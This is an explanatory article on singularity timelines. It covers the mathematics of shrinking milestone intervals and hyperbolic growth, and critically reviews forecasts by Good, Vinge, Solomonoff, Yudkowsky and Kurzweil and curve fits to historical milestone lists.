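# Singularity timelines: forecasts of superhuman AI and the shrinking intervals between milestones

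## What a singularity timeline claims and how shrinking intervals add up

A singularity timeline is a forecast that puts dates on a series of technological advances. It usually starts with artificial intelligence that matches people, goes on to AI that far exceeds them, and may continue with whatever the forecaster expects such AI to bring about. In many timelines the gaps between advances shrink, for example from ten years to five to two and a half. If the gaps shrink fast enough, an infinite series of advances fits before a single date, which some forecasters call the singularity.

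Here, a milestone is a defined event that a timeline dates, such as AI matching human researchers. An interval is the time between one milestone and the next. The interval ratio is the length of an interval divided by the length of the one before it. Ten years followed by five gives a ratio of 0.5, and any ratio below 1 means that the intervals are shrinking. The limiting date is the date that the milestones converge on as the intervals between them shrink toward zero.

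The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, for instance by going to infinity. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technical change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, and the passage gives no date and does not mention intelligent machines. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularized the term, describing in the essay *Technological Singularity* a point where "our old models must be discarded".

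Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that every careful account since has included acceleration, a break in history and superintelligence, but that the accounts disagree on causes, timescale and even whether the singularity is an event or a period. People now use the word even more loosely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, pointed out that Altman means a gradual change that begins while daily life still looks normal, whereas the futurist Ray Kurzweil means an unmistakable break. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places humanity only in the "foothills", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that people now use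 the word for any rapid AI take-off, including ones whose growth curve has no mathematical singularity. A forecast with "singularity" in its title therefore may not contain a limiting date.

### Defining the milestones

Most timelines turn on two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both phrases leave a lot of room. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The bar in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", which its authors propose to check with the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues want a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated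 experts who work on one problem for ten years. (The experts get only the technology of 2010, so that they can't cheat by building a superintelligence first.)

The interval between the two milestones depends on these choices as well as on the technology. A forecaster who dates superintelligence from when AI beats the best individual expert will forecast a shorter interval than one who waits until it beats a whole research field, even if both expect the same systems to be built at the same times.

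Nobody can check a date for AGI without a definition of AGI. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had been achieved. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the remark and noted that the term has no agreed meaning. Huang repeated the claim in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the same view. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) found no definition, test or threshold in either man's September statement.

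### Three claims in one forecast

Suppose a forecaster writes that human-level AI will arrive in 2050, that progress is accelerating, and that later milestones will come faster and faster until 2070. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The date claim, that a milestone will arrive by a given year, doesn't require progress to accelerate. Progress at a constant or even slowing pace will reach human level if it doesn't level off first, so a forecaster who predicts human-level AI by 2050 could be right even if the intervals between milestones aren't shrinking.

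Testing the claim that progress is speeding up requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains, and no agreed scale exists for intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses chess programs to show how much the choice of scale matters. Their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line, but because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Lists of milestones have the same problem, since someone has to decide that the step from the first milestone to the second is as big as the step from the second to the third.

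The limit claim is that the intervals will keep shrinking, fast enough for the milestones to converge on a limiting date. It is by far the strongest claim, and acceleration alone does not establish it. Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would eventually exceed any exponential but remain finite on every date.

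### The limiting date of a shrinking series

Let t₀ be the date of the first milestone, g the length of the first interval and r the interval ratio, and suppose that r never changes. The intervals are then g, gr, gr² and so on. Call the sum of the first n of them S:

S = g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying by r moves every term along by one place, so subtracting rS from S cancels everything except the two ends:

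S − rS = g − grⁿ, and therefore S = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

When r is below 1, rⁿ dwindles towards zero as n grows, and the sum settles at g/(1 − r). The limiting date T is

T = t₀ + g/(1 − r)

When r is 1 or more, the sum grows without bound and there is no limiting date.

Here is an invented example, with no real forecast behind it. Human-level AI arrives in 2050 and the next milestone follows ten years later.

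| Interval ratio | First four milestones | Limiting date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2050, 2060, 2065, 2067.5 | 2070 |
| 0.8 | 2050, 2060, 2068, 2074.4 | 2100 |
| 0.9 | 2050, 2060, 2069, 2077.1 | 2150 |
| 1 | 2050, 2060, 2070, 2080 | none |

The first two milestones are the same in every row. The third falls in 2068 with a ratio of 0.8 and in 2069 with a ratio of 0.9, and this one-year difference moves the limiting date by half a century. If the third milestone fell in 2070, there would be no limiting date.

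Errors in the other inputs have more limited effects. If the first milestone comes five years late, so does the limit, and a first interval of twelve years instead of ten lengthens the whole span by a fifth. Errors in the ratio r can matter far more because the formula for the span divides by 1 − r, which approaches zero as r nears 1. With a ten-year first interval, raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about two years to the limiting date, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds a hundred. A forecaster who estimates the ratio from a handful of milestones with debatable dates can't expect to know the limiting date to within decades unless the ratio is well below 1.

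The classic argument for expecting a constant ratio is a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. In the model, computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI takes over the research behind the doubling. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them work twice as fast too, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The intervals add up to a limit of 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote out a similar halving sequence. Ord notes that the model leaves out the time needed to make new chips and the fact that each doubling has historically taken more labour and capital than the last.

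Intervals can also shrink for ever without converging on a date. Dividing 10 years by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on gives intervals of 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 years. These become arbitrarily short, but their sum grows without limit as the interval ratio approaches 1. The series starts with ten years and then five, like the halving series, but passes 2070 during its fourth interval. According to Ord's analysis, shrinking the intervals only slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01 instead of 1/n, is enough to produce a limiting date.

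### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Some forecasters start from a curve instead of a list of milestones. The familiar curve is exponential growth, in which a quantity x grows in proportion to its size:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀eᵏᵗ

Its doubling time is about 0.69/k at every point, and x never reaches infinity at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth, in its simplest form, is

x = C/(T − t)

where C is a constant and T is the limiting date. Here dx/dt = x²/C, so doubling x quadruples the speed of growth, where on an exponential it would only double it.

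The halving follows directly from the formula. At time t there are T − t years left. For x to double, the denominator has to halve, which happens when half of the remaining time has gone. The next doubling uses up half of what is then left, and so on. The doublings are milestones with an interval ratio of exactly 0.5. (Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted very nearly this curve to world population in 1960.)

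Setting C to 20 years and T to 2070 reproduces the top row of the table: x is 1 in 2050, 2 in 2060, 4 in 2065 and 8 in 2067.5. An exponential that also goes from 1 to 2 between 2050 and 2060 is hard to tell apart from this hyperbola at first. In 2055 the exponential is slightly higher, at 1.41 against 1.33. By 2065 the hyperbola is higher, at 4 against 2.8, and by 2069 it has reached 20 against 3.7. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, call hyperbolic growth deceptive because it is slower than exponential growth for most of its course. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) presents a model that ends in a singularity and finds it fully consistent with current exponential trends. That is a fair result, but it also means that those trends give no particular support to the singularity.

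Both curves belong to a wider family, dx/dt = kxᵖ. Growth is exponential when p = 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when p is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so p = 2 gives the ratio of 0.5, while p = 1.1 gives a ratio of about 0.93. Because p determines this ratio, the date of the limit is also sensitive to p. With a first doubling of ten years, the limit is about 149 years away if p = 1.1 and about 294 years away if p = 1.05.

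Every curve in this family that grows faster than exponentially has a limiting date, but Ord shows that this comes from the formula and isn't true of all superexponential growth. Growth at the rate dx/dt = x log x is superexponential, meaning that its doubling time keeps falling, but the nth doubling time falls only in proportion to 1/n, so the sum of the doubling times grows without limit and there is no limiting date. Once Ord allows for the time that each round of improvement takes, superexponential growth without a limiting date becomes the normal case.

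### What happens at the limiting date

The formula divides by zero at the limiting date, T, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the curve fits for a while and stops fitting some time before T.

In the invented halving series, the fourteenth milestone falls less than a day before the limit, with infinitely many more to come in the remaining hours. No milestone that involves making a chip or running a long experiment can happen that fast. Ord puts the time for one round of AI-driven improvement at seconds for the software wrapped around a model, months for a better way of training one, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. AI might shorten all of these a great deal, but probably not to zero, and with any minimum interval there is no limiting date. If the intervals in the example halve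 until they reach one year and then stay there, milestones arrive once a year indefinitely. Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before the singularity.

Sornette and Cauwels, who study market bubbles, use a dripping tap as a physical example. The neck of water holding the drop thins faster and faster, and the equations describing the thinning have a singularity at a finite time. In reality, the neck breaks and the drop falls. They find the date of a singularity informative because the model fails there, which means something has to change slightly before it. In a market, that change may be a crash. On this reading, a limiting date is the latest time at which the present pattern can end, but it doesn't show what will replace it. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes a similar split among people who fit such curves to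 long-run history. Some take the singularity as a sign that growth must slow, and others as a sign of a technological transition ahead.

Some quantities can also go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which measures how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. If a system becomes perfectly reliable at some kind of task, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, while its success rate reaches 100%.

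### What could count as evidence

The date claim is the easiest to test. Once the date has passed, anyone can check whether the forecast was right, if the forecaster defined the milestone. Before then, the evidence includes surveys of researchers, the arguments of individual forecasters, and the accuracy of earlier forecasts of the same kind.

The best evidence for the speed-up claim is repeated measurement of AI on one scale over several years, along with direct estimates of how much AI helps its developers. Long series of population and economic output, and lists of turning points in history, reach much further back. But they provide less evidence about AI, and they depend on someone's choice of what to count or reconstruction of ancient numbers.

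Measurements cannot settle the limit claim. Ord stresses that whether a process has a singularity depends on its entire future course, because weak growth can give way to more extreme growth later, and the reverse. Ord would still treat accelerating returns over a measured range as some evidence for a singularity. The rest of the evidence has to come from the mechanism: how strongly better AI speeds up AI research, whether new ideas get harder to find, and how short a round of improvement can become. Ord proposes that the leading AI companies report how short a round can become.

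## Dated timelines written by individual forecasters, including those that run past 2050

Many of the timelines that later writers repeat go back to the statistician I. J. Good, Ray Solomonoff, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil. All five expected intelligent machines to help machines improve faster. Good and Vinge dated the first superhuman machine but did not estimate the intervals between later milestones. To estimate those intervals, Solomonoff solved a pair of equations, Yudkowsky carried over the doubling time of computers, and Kurzweil extrapolated the price of computing.

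### Good and Vinge: a date without a schedule

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century. In a 1959 report, which Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes, Good had given a narrower estimate, that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That gives a window from about 1972 to 1989.

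In the 1965 paper, Good described the conclusions as "primarily the opinions of the writer" and gave no calculation for the end-of-century date. Good did expect large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and people working closely with computers to achieve enough by then to attract large grants.

Good estimated the cost of moving from human-level to ultraintelligent machines, but not how long it would take. He thought that if a machine of ordinary human ability could be built, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no reason for the factor of two. A price trend would convert this cost into a time interval, though Good didn't make the conversion. If hardware prices halve every four years, the figure Solomonoff used twenty years later, then waiting four years has the same effect as doubling the budget.

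Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe. If they were right, the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain, and Vinge accepted that the singularity might then never come.

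Vinge expected the first superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", but did not say how much shorter. Vinge offered only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, for what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. Vinge's main point was that people cannot see past the creation of superhuman intelligence, so a dated schedule for the years afterwards would have undercut it.

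### Solomonoff's lettered milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out the intervals between milestones in more detail. Milestone A is the 1956 Dartmouth summer study group that opened the modern phase of AI research, and six more milestones were still to come.

| Milestone | Description | Time after the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
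| C and D | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself; a machine that can read almost any English text | 5 or 10 years |
| E | Problem solving near human level in several fields | A few years |
| F | Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | About 10 years |
| G | Capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years |

Solomonoff's early intervals are judgments. He allowed up to fifty years for Milestone B because few people were working on general theory, and commercial success was drawing bright graduate students towards industrial applications. He gave more of an argument for the ten years before Milestone F. He thought it would take about that long to build ten thousand copies of the first human-level machine, with hardware prices halving every four years and the artificial computer scientists helping.

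The last interval comes from a model. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community alone counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, set to 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, money buys researchers at the current price. In the second, the price falls faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a purely human community halves the price every four years, as in the past. Differentiating the first equation, substituting the second and integrating gives

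dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. For any positive R, c goes to infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the human community has, and the infinity point is about 4.6 years away. It is about 11 years away with R = 0.1 and about 21.5 years away with R = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

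Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Repeated halving would bring this down to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1 and puts the infinity point at about 2036.

The intervals in the lettered list don't shrink, since ten years come before Milestone F and eleven before Milestone G. But within those final eleven years, the research community's doubling time does shrink. With R = 0.1, the equation gives about 5.3 years for the first doubling, 2.8 for the second, and 1.4 for the third.

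Solomonoff warned that an infinity of this kind usually means the equations are breaking down. But he thought it "very likely" that the community could still grow by a factor of at least 100 in the eleven years, which was enough for Milestone G. The equation reaches that factor only about six weeks before the infinity point, when the price of computing would be halving every two weeks. So even the cautious forecast requires the model to stay accurate until shortly before the infinity point.

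Solomonoff identified the continued fall in prices as the critical assumption. Past declines had relied on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and Solomonoff had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. In an afterthought, Solomonoff added that the estimated hardware cost of one brain might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, and the estimated machine size needed to match the community too high by at least as much. If prices halve every four years, each of these errors would shift the date by 6 to 13 years, in opposite directions.

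### Yudkowsky's halving series

Yudkowsky's 1996 web essay "Staring into the Singularity" opens with the best-known version of the halving argument. In the passage, which Papworth (2005) reproduces in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, AIs that have reached human equivalence double their speed after two years, then one year, then six months. The halving intervals add up to four years, as in the toy model that Ord retells.

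The starting date changed from version to version. The text that the economist Robin Hanson quoted in 1998 had computers reaching human equivalence around 2035, which puts the limiting date at about 2039. Papworth's text gave 2021. The four-year interval between the starting and limiting dates stayed the same because it comes from the two-year doubling time, not the starting date.

Replying to a mailing-list message containing the argument, Hanson (1996) objected that "Computer power does not equal smartness", and that Yudkowsky still had to show that computing power would double every two subjective years, meaning years as the faster machines experience them. In a longer message, *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) tried to work out what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. It might be the thinking done by all of humanity, but humanity grew greatly over a long period in which computers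 didn't improve at all. It might instead be the work done in computer hardware research, but then doubling times should have shortened in proportion as the field grew. Hanson believed that they hadn't over the previous half-century, but asked whether anyone had figures. He also didn't expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers the next year would double the pace of improvement.

Sullivan (1998) questioned the baseline, a two-year doubling that Yudkowsky had attributed to "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers were already using each generation of chips to help design the next, running programs that laid out new chips and simulated them before they were built. If faster computers speed up chip design as strongly as the halving series requires, the doubling times should already have shortened somewhat.

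### What each doubling costs

The halving series depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Solomonoff's second equation includes the same assumption, because in it every halving of the price takes four years of work by a community the size of the human one.

Suppose instead that each doubling takes f times as much research as the one before. The machines also work twice as fast after each doubling, so the ratio of each interval to the previous one is f/2. With f = 1 the ratio is 0.5 and the series ends after four years. With f = 1.5 the ratio is 0.75 and the series takes eight years. With f = 1.9 it takes forty. At f = 2 the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and computer speed keeps doubling every two years, as it did before AI took over the research. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

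So the argument requires only that research difficulty grow by less than a factor of two per doubling, not that it stay constant. This is a weaker assumption than Yudkowsky's, but the series still can't establish it. Current models estimate this relationship instead of assuming it, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a probability of about 60% that software progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, after the initial speed-up from automated research.

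Yudkowsky (1998) replied to Hanson within three hours and conceded most of the criticism. He wrote that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He said it was "not justified" to continue the doublings forever, or to assume that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as people. He defended the scenario as a "least-case argument" in which progress stops following the human curve even when only faster thinking is considered, leaving out better thinking and new technologies such as nanotechnology.

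The usual defence of such scenarios is that they make assumptions explicit. This has some merit. Hanson could see which assumption to attack because Yudkowsky had written the series down, and nobody could have done the same with Vinge's "still-shorter time scale". But if the series is an illustration, the four years are too, and nobody should use them to date anything.

The same message contains a second forecast, whose intervals do not come from the halving series. Given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, Yudkowsky expected to have an AI with superhuman technological and scientific abilities running within five years, and expected the singularity between one hour and one year after that. His stated reason for believing in the singularity was "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

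### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on character and speech recognition, has published the most detailed timeline of the five. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In the 2009 chapter, only a supercomputer can match the computing power of one human brain. By 2019, a $4,000 computer can match it, and people frequently but not rigorously report that computers have passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. By 2029, $1,000 buys the computing power of a thousand brains and machines pass the test routinely, though people still argue about how machine and human intelligence compare. Life expectancy is over 100 in 2019 and 120 in 2029. In the 2099 chapter, people and computers have merged and life expectancy has no fixed limit.

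*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) reduced Kurzweil's schedule to the two dates people now associate with him: human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both. The milestones have changed more than the dates. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that machines would routinely pass the Turing test in 2029, although people would still dispute how they compared with humans. His later wording, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), sets a higher bar, with AI able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. He says that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

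The sixteen years between the two dates are therefore the time it takes to grow to a chosen size, which is still finite in 2045. If computing power doubles every ten months, choosing a millionfold increase instead of a billionfold one makes the date about eight years earlier, in 2037, and choosing a trillionfold increase moves it past 2050.

### The price of computing

To get these dates, Kurzweil first estimates how much computing a human brain does. He then extrapolates the past fall in the price of computing to find when $1,000 will buy that much, and adds some years for software. By the same extrapolation, $1,000 later buys the computing power of many brains and eventually of the whole human race.

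Kurzweil expects the curve to continue because of the "law of accelerating returns". In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he says that in every evolutionary process, as order grows exponentially, "the time between salient events grows shorter". He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to end by 2020 and another technology to take over. A chart of past milestones also supports the law, but the future dates rest on computing. For example, the first $1,000 computer able to run a million instructions per second took ninety years to arrive, but by the time of the article, a $1,000 computer gained that much speed every day. Any exponential produces this pattern, even though its doubling time stays constant.

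Kurzweil's later essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) makes the stronger claim that there is "even exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth". The blog post *Ray Kurzweil* (A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way, 2004) lists the dates that follow.

| What the money buys | Date | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain's computing power for $1,000 | 2023 | – |
| One human brain's computing power for one cent | 2037 | 14 years |
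| The human race's computing power for $1,000 | 2049 | 12 years |
| The human race's computing power for one cent | 2059 | 10 years |

If the human race counts as ten billion brains, each step in this table is a 100,000-fold fall in the price of computing. The steps are equal and the intervals between them shrink from 14 years to 12 to 10, so the table forecasts a real acceleration, which continues past 2050. The average time for computing power per dollar to double falls from ten months in the first interval to about seven in the last.

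The schedule still has no limiting date. Apart from constants, a growth rate that grows exponentially gives Ord's x log x curve, whose doubling times keep shrinking but never converge on a date.

The dates in this schedule depend mostly on the short doubling time and only slightly on the acceleration. If every step took 14 years, as the first does, the last date would slip only from 2059 to 2065. But the long-run pace has been slower. The New Republic's *The Prophet* gives a 20-quadrillion-fold improvement in 80 years, or one doubling about every 18 months. At that pace from 2023, computing power equal to the human race's would cost one cent in about 2097. Kurzweil would reply that the average includes slow early decades, which is fair if the doubling time has been falling. The dates after 2023 depend on that decline being real and continuing.

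Kurzweil's date for brain-level hardware also varied. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked*, he expected such hardware to be available for $1,000 by 2020 and the software around 2030. The essay of the same year gave 2023 for the hardware. At ten months per doubling, the three-year difference corresponds to a factor of about twelve in the price or in the estimate of how much computation a brain does.

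The ten years for software matter more. The price curve can't show how long it takes to discover how to make a machine intelligent, so this part of the 2029 date is a judgment added to a trend. Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky also applies here.

Kurzweil sometimes doesn't extrapolate from the curve when he describes progress beyond human level. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes a passage from *The Singularity Is Near* about a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster. One year would be like a millennium for them, and they would make a century of progress in an hour. The first figure comes from the thousandfold speed alone. The second multiplies the speed by the intelligence, since a million hours is a little over a century. This treats being a thousand times more intelligent as the same thing as having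 a thousand times longer to think, and it assumes that the scientists never have to wait for experiments or factories.

### Milestones dated 2050 or later

Vinge, Good and Yudkowsky put their main events before 2050. Moravec predicted in 1998 that AI would reach human level by 2040 and go far beyond it by 2050. Solomonoff's milestones extend past 2050 only at the late end of their ranges. The transcriber of the online edition added up the intervals and got 2022 to 2076 for Milestone G. The late dates come from the fifty years allowed for Milestone B.

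| Date | Milestone | Source | Year of writing | Since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | Intelligence far beyond human level | Moravec | 1998 | 10 years |
| 2055 at the latest | Near-human problem solving in several fields (E) | Solomonoff | 1985 | about 10 years |
| 2059 | The human race's computing power for one cent | Kurzweil | 2001 | 10 years |
| 2065 at the latest | Capacity of the computer science community (F) | Solomonoff | 1985 | 10 years |
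| 2076 at the latest | Many times that capacity (G) | Solomonoff | 1985 | 11 years |
| 2099 | People and computers merged | Kurzweil | 1999 | 70 years |

Kurzweil derived the interval before 2059 from a trend in the price of computing, which doesn't measure what anyone can do with it. Solomonoff derived the eleven years before Milestone G from equations, but he assumed the constants and assumed that every halving costs the same. The ten years before Milestone E have even less support, since Solomonoff wrote "only a few years more" and the transcriber added the figure of ten, with a question mark.

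The 2099 chapter is closer to fiction. In the prediction chapters, Kurzweil talks to an invented character called Molly, who seems to live in the year in question and describes it. The 70-year gap before 2099 is also the longest in the table. The earlier prediction chapters are 10 years apart, so the intervals get much longer if the chapters are read as a list of milestones, although the book's central law is that they get shorter.

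None of these forecasters puts superhuman AI around 2050 and then assigns a shorter interval to each later milestone. Solomonoff's model comes closest when its latest dates are used. If Milestone F arrives in 2065 and the infinity point follows eleven years later, in 2076, the research community doubles in about 2070, 2073 and 2074.

Such a timeline is also easy to make by moving Yudkowsky's series to a new starting date. If AI reaches human equivalence in 2050, the first three doublings fall in 2052, 2053 and mid-2053, and the limiting date is 2054, provided that each doubling takes the same research effort as the last.

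## Lists of historical milestones fitted to a limiting date

Kurzweil derives future dates from the price of computing, but he bases the law behind them partly on a chart of past events. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) includes several versions of this chart, titled "Countdown to Singularity", in which events from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. Other people have since fitted curves to similar lists and calculated the date at which the intervals converge. If the lists are sound, they are strong evidence for the limit claim, because the intervals would have been shrinking for four billion years.

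### From a list of events to a date

The compiler first chooses events, usually from the Big Bang or the origin of life to something recent, then records how many years ago each one happened and how many years passed before the next. On one list that Kurzweil used, by the physicist Theodore Modis, life began 4 billion years ago and the first cells with nuclei came 2 billion years later. The industrial revolution began 225 years ago, and modern physics, radio and the car followed 125 years later.

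The compiler then plots each event's age and the interval to the next event on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten, so billions of years and decades fit on one page. The points fall close to a straight line on which the interval is about half the event's age.

The line doesn't give a date until someone decides what "years ago" counts back from. So the last step is to count back from an unknown limiting date T instead of the present, and to try different values of T until the line fits best. In symbols, the rate at which milestones arrive (one divided by the interval) is

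rate = C/(T − t)

where t is the date of a milestone and C is a constant. This is the simple hyperbola again, with milestones per year as the growing quantity. Each interval equals the time left until T divided by C, which makes the interval ratio 1 − 1/C. When C is 2, every interval uses up half of the remaining time. Two thousand years before the limit, milestones come about once in a thousand years, and two hundred years before it they come about once a century.

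### What Kurzweil's chart supports

Kurzweil did not calculate a limiting date from the chart, but readers extended the line. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum wrote that, based on this chart, the singularity should be "right on our doorstep, not 40 years away". Kurzweil replied by email that extending a plot with two logarithmic axes is not valid, and that a valid chart needs a linear time axis.

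The writer Kevin Kelly took the objection further on The Technium, arguing that any graph of this kind will show a singularity at time zero, which is now. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity. This clarifies the term but doesn't answer Kelly's point about the chart. If extending the line isn't justified, the chart can at most show that intervals have shrunk so far, and can't be used to predict a date.

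Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that Kurzweil also misread the shape of the curve, calling the acceleration exponential when the plotted points follow a hyperbola. A few pages later, Kurzweil draws a hyperbola to explain what a mathematical singularity is, but he doesn't connect it to the plotted points.

### Two lists with nearly the same limit

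Modis published his list in 2002, with 28 "canonical" milestones distilled from thirteen sources, including a museum timeline, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a list from the biochemist Paul Boyer. Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang, which left 27. In 2003, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

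Korotayev fitted the hyperbola to both:

- Modis and Kurzweil: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)
- Panov: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

The interval ratios are about 0.51 and 0.47. In both cases R², the share of the variation the curve accounts for, is about 0.999.

Korotayev had "serious doubts" about such lists, but the agreement between Modis's and Panov's changed his mind. He still objects to many of the events and dates. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and had no source in common, since Modis used Western publications and Panov mostly Russian ones. The origin of life is the only event with much the same name and date in both lists, yet their limiting dates are only two years apart. Both are also close to the limiting date in Heinz von Foerster's equation for world population, though Korotayev thinks the near-identical dates are largely a coincidence.

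The close fit is less remarkable than it looks because the intervals span eight powers of ten, from billions of years down to decades. On a logarithmic scale that wide, R² would still be around 0.996 even if the intervals typically missed the fitted line by about 40%.

The early events also barely constrain the limiting date. Moving the limit from 2000 to 2029 changes the time remaining at the origin of life by less than one part in a hundred million, but raises the time remaining in 1950 from 50 years to 79. The long history mostly determines the interval ratio, while a few recent entries determine the limit. Panov's list has an interval of 41 years between the information revolution of 1950 and the communist collapse of 1991. Multiplying 41 by 1.886 gives 77 years, which added to 1950 gives 2027, so this interval alone reproduces the fitted limit. If the list ended with the Internet in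 1995, as Modis's does, the same calculation would give 2035. The two lists agree on the limit largely because both have a milestone in 1950 and another in the 1990s.

Korotayev has a better argument that the lists reflect something real. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that during human history the world's population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 from one of Panov's revolutions to the next. The intervals shrank by about the same factor. One would expect this if more people produce more inventions and inventions allow more people to live. But the population stopped growing hyperbolically in the early 1970s, so this mechanism implies a slowdown from then on. Korotayev therefore treats the limiting date as an inflection point, after which change slows.

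### Other limits from the same events

Panov had already calculated a limit of 2004 from his own list, assuming that each phase was shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he found to be 2.67 (an interval ratio of 0.37). *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* refits both lists and gets 2016 for Panov's, with an error margin of 3 years, and 2058 for Modis's, with a margin of 18 years. However, the paper mistakenly counts Modis's ages back from 2020 instead of 2000, the year Modis used. Correcting this changes the 2058 date to about 2038.

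| List | Fitted by | Limiting date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis and Kurzweil | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis and Kurzweil | *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* | 2058, or 2038 when corrected |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov | *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* | 2016 |
| Sergey Grinchenko, 2001 | Grinchenko | 1981 |

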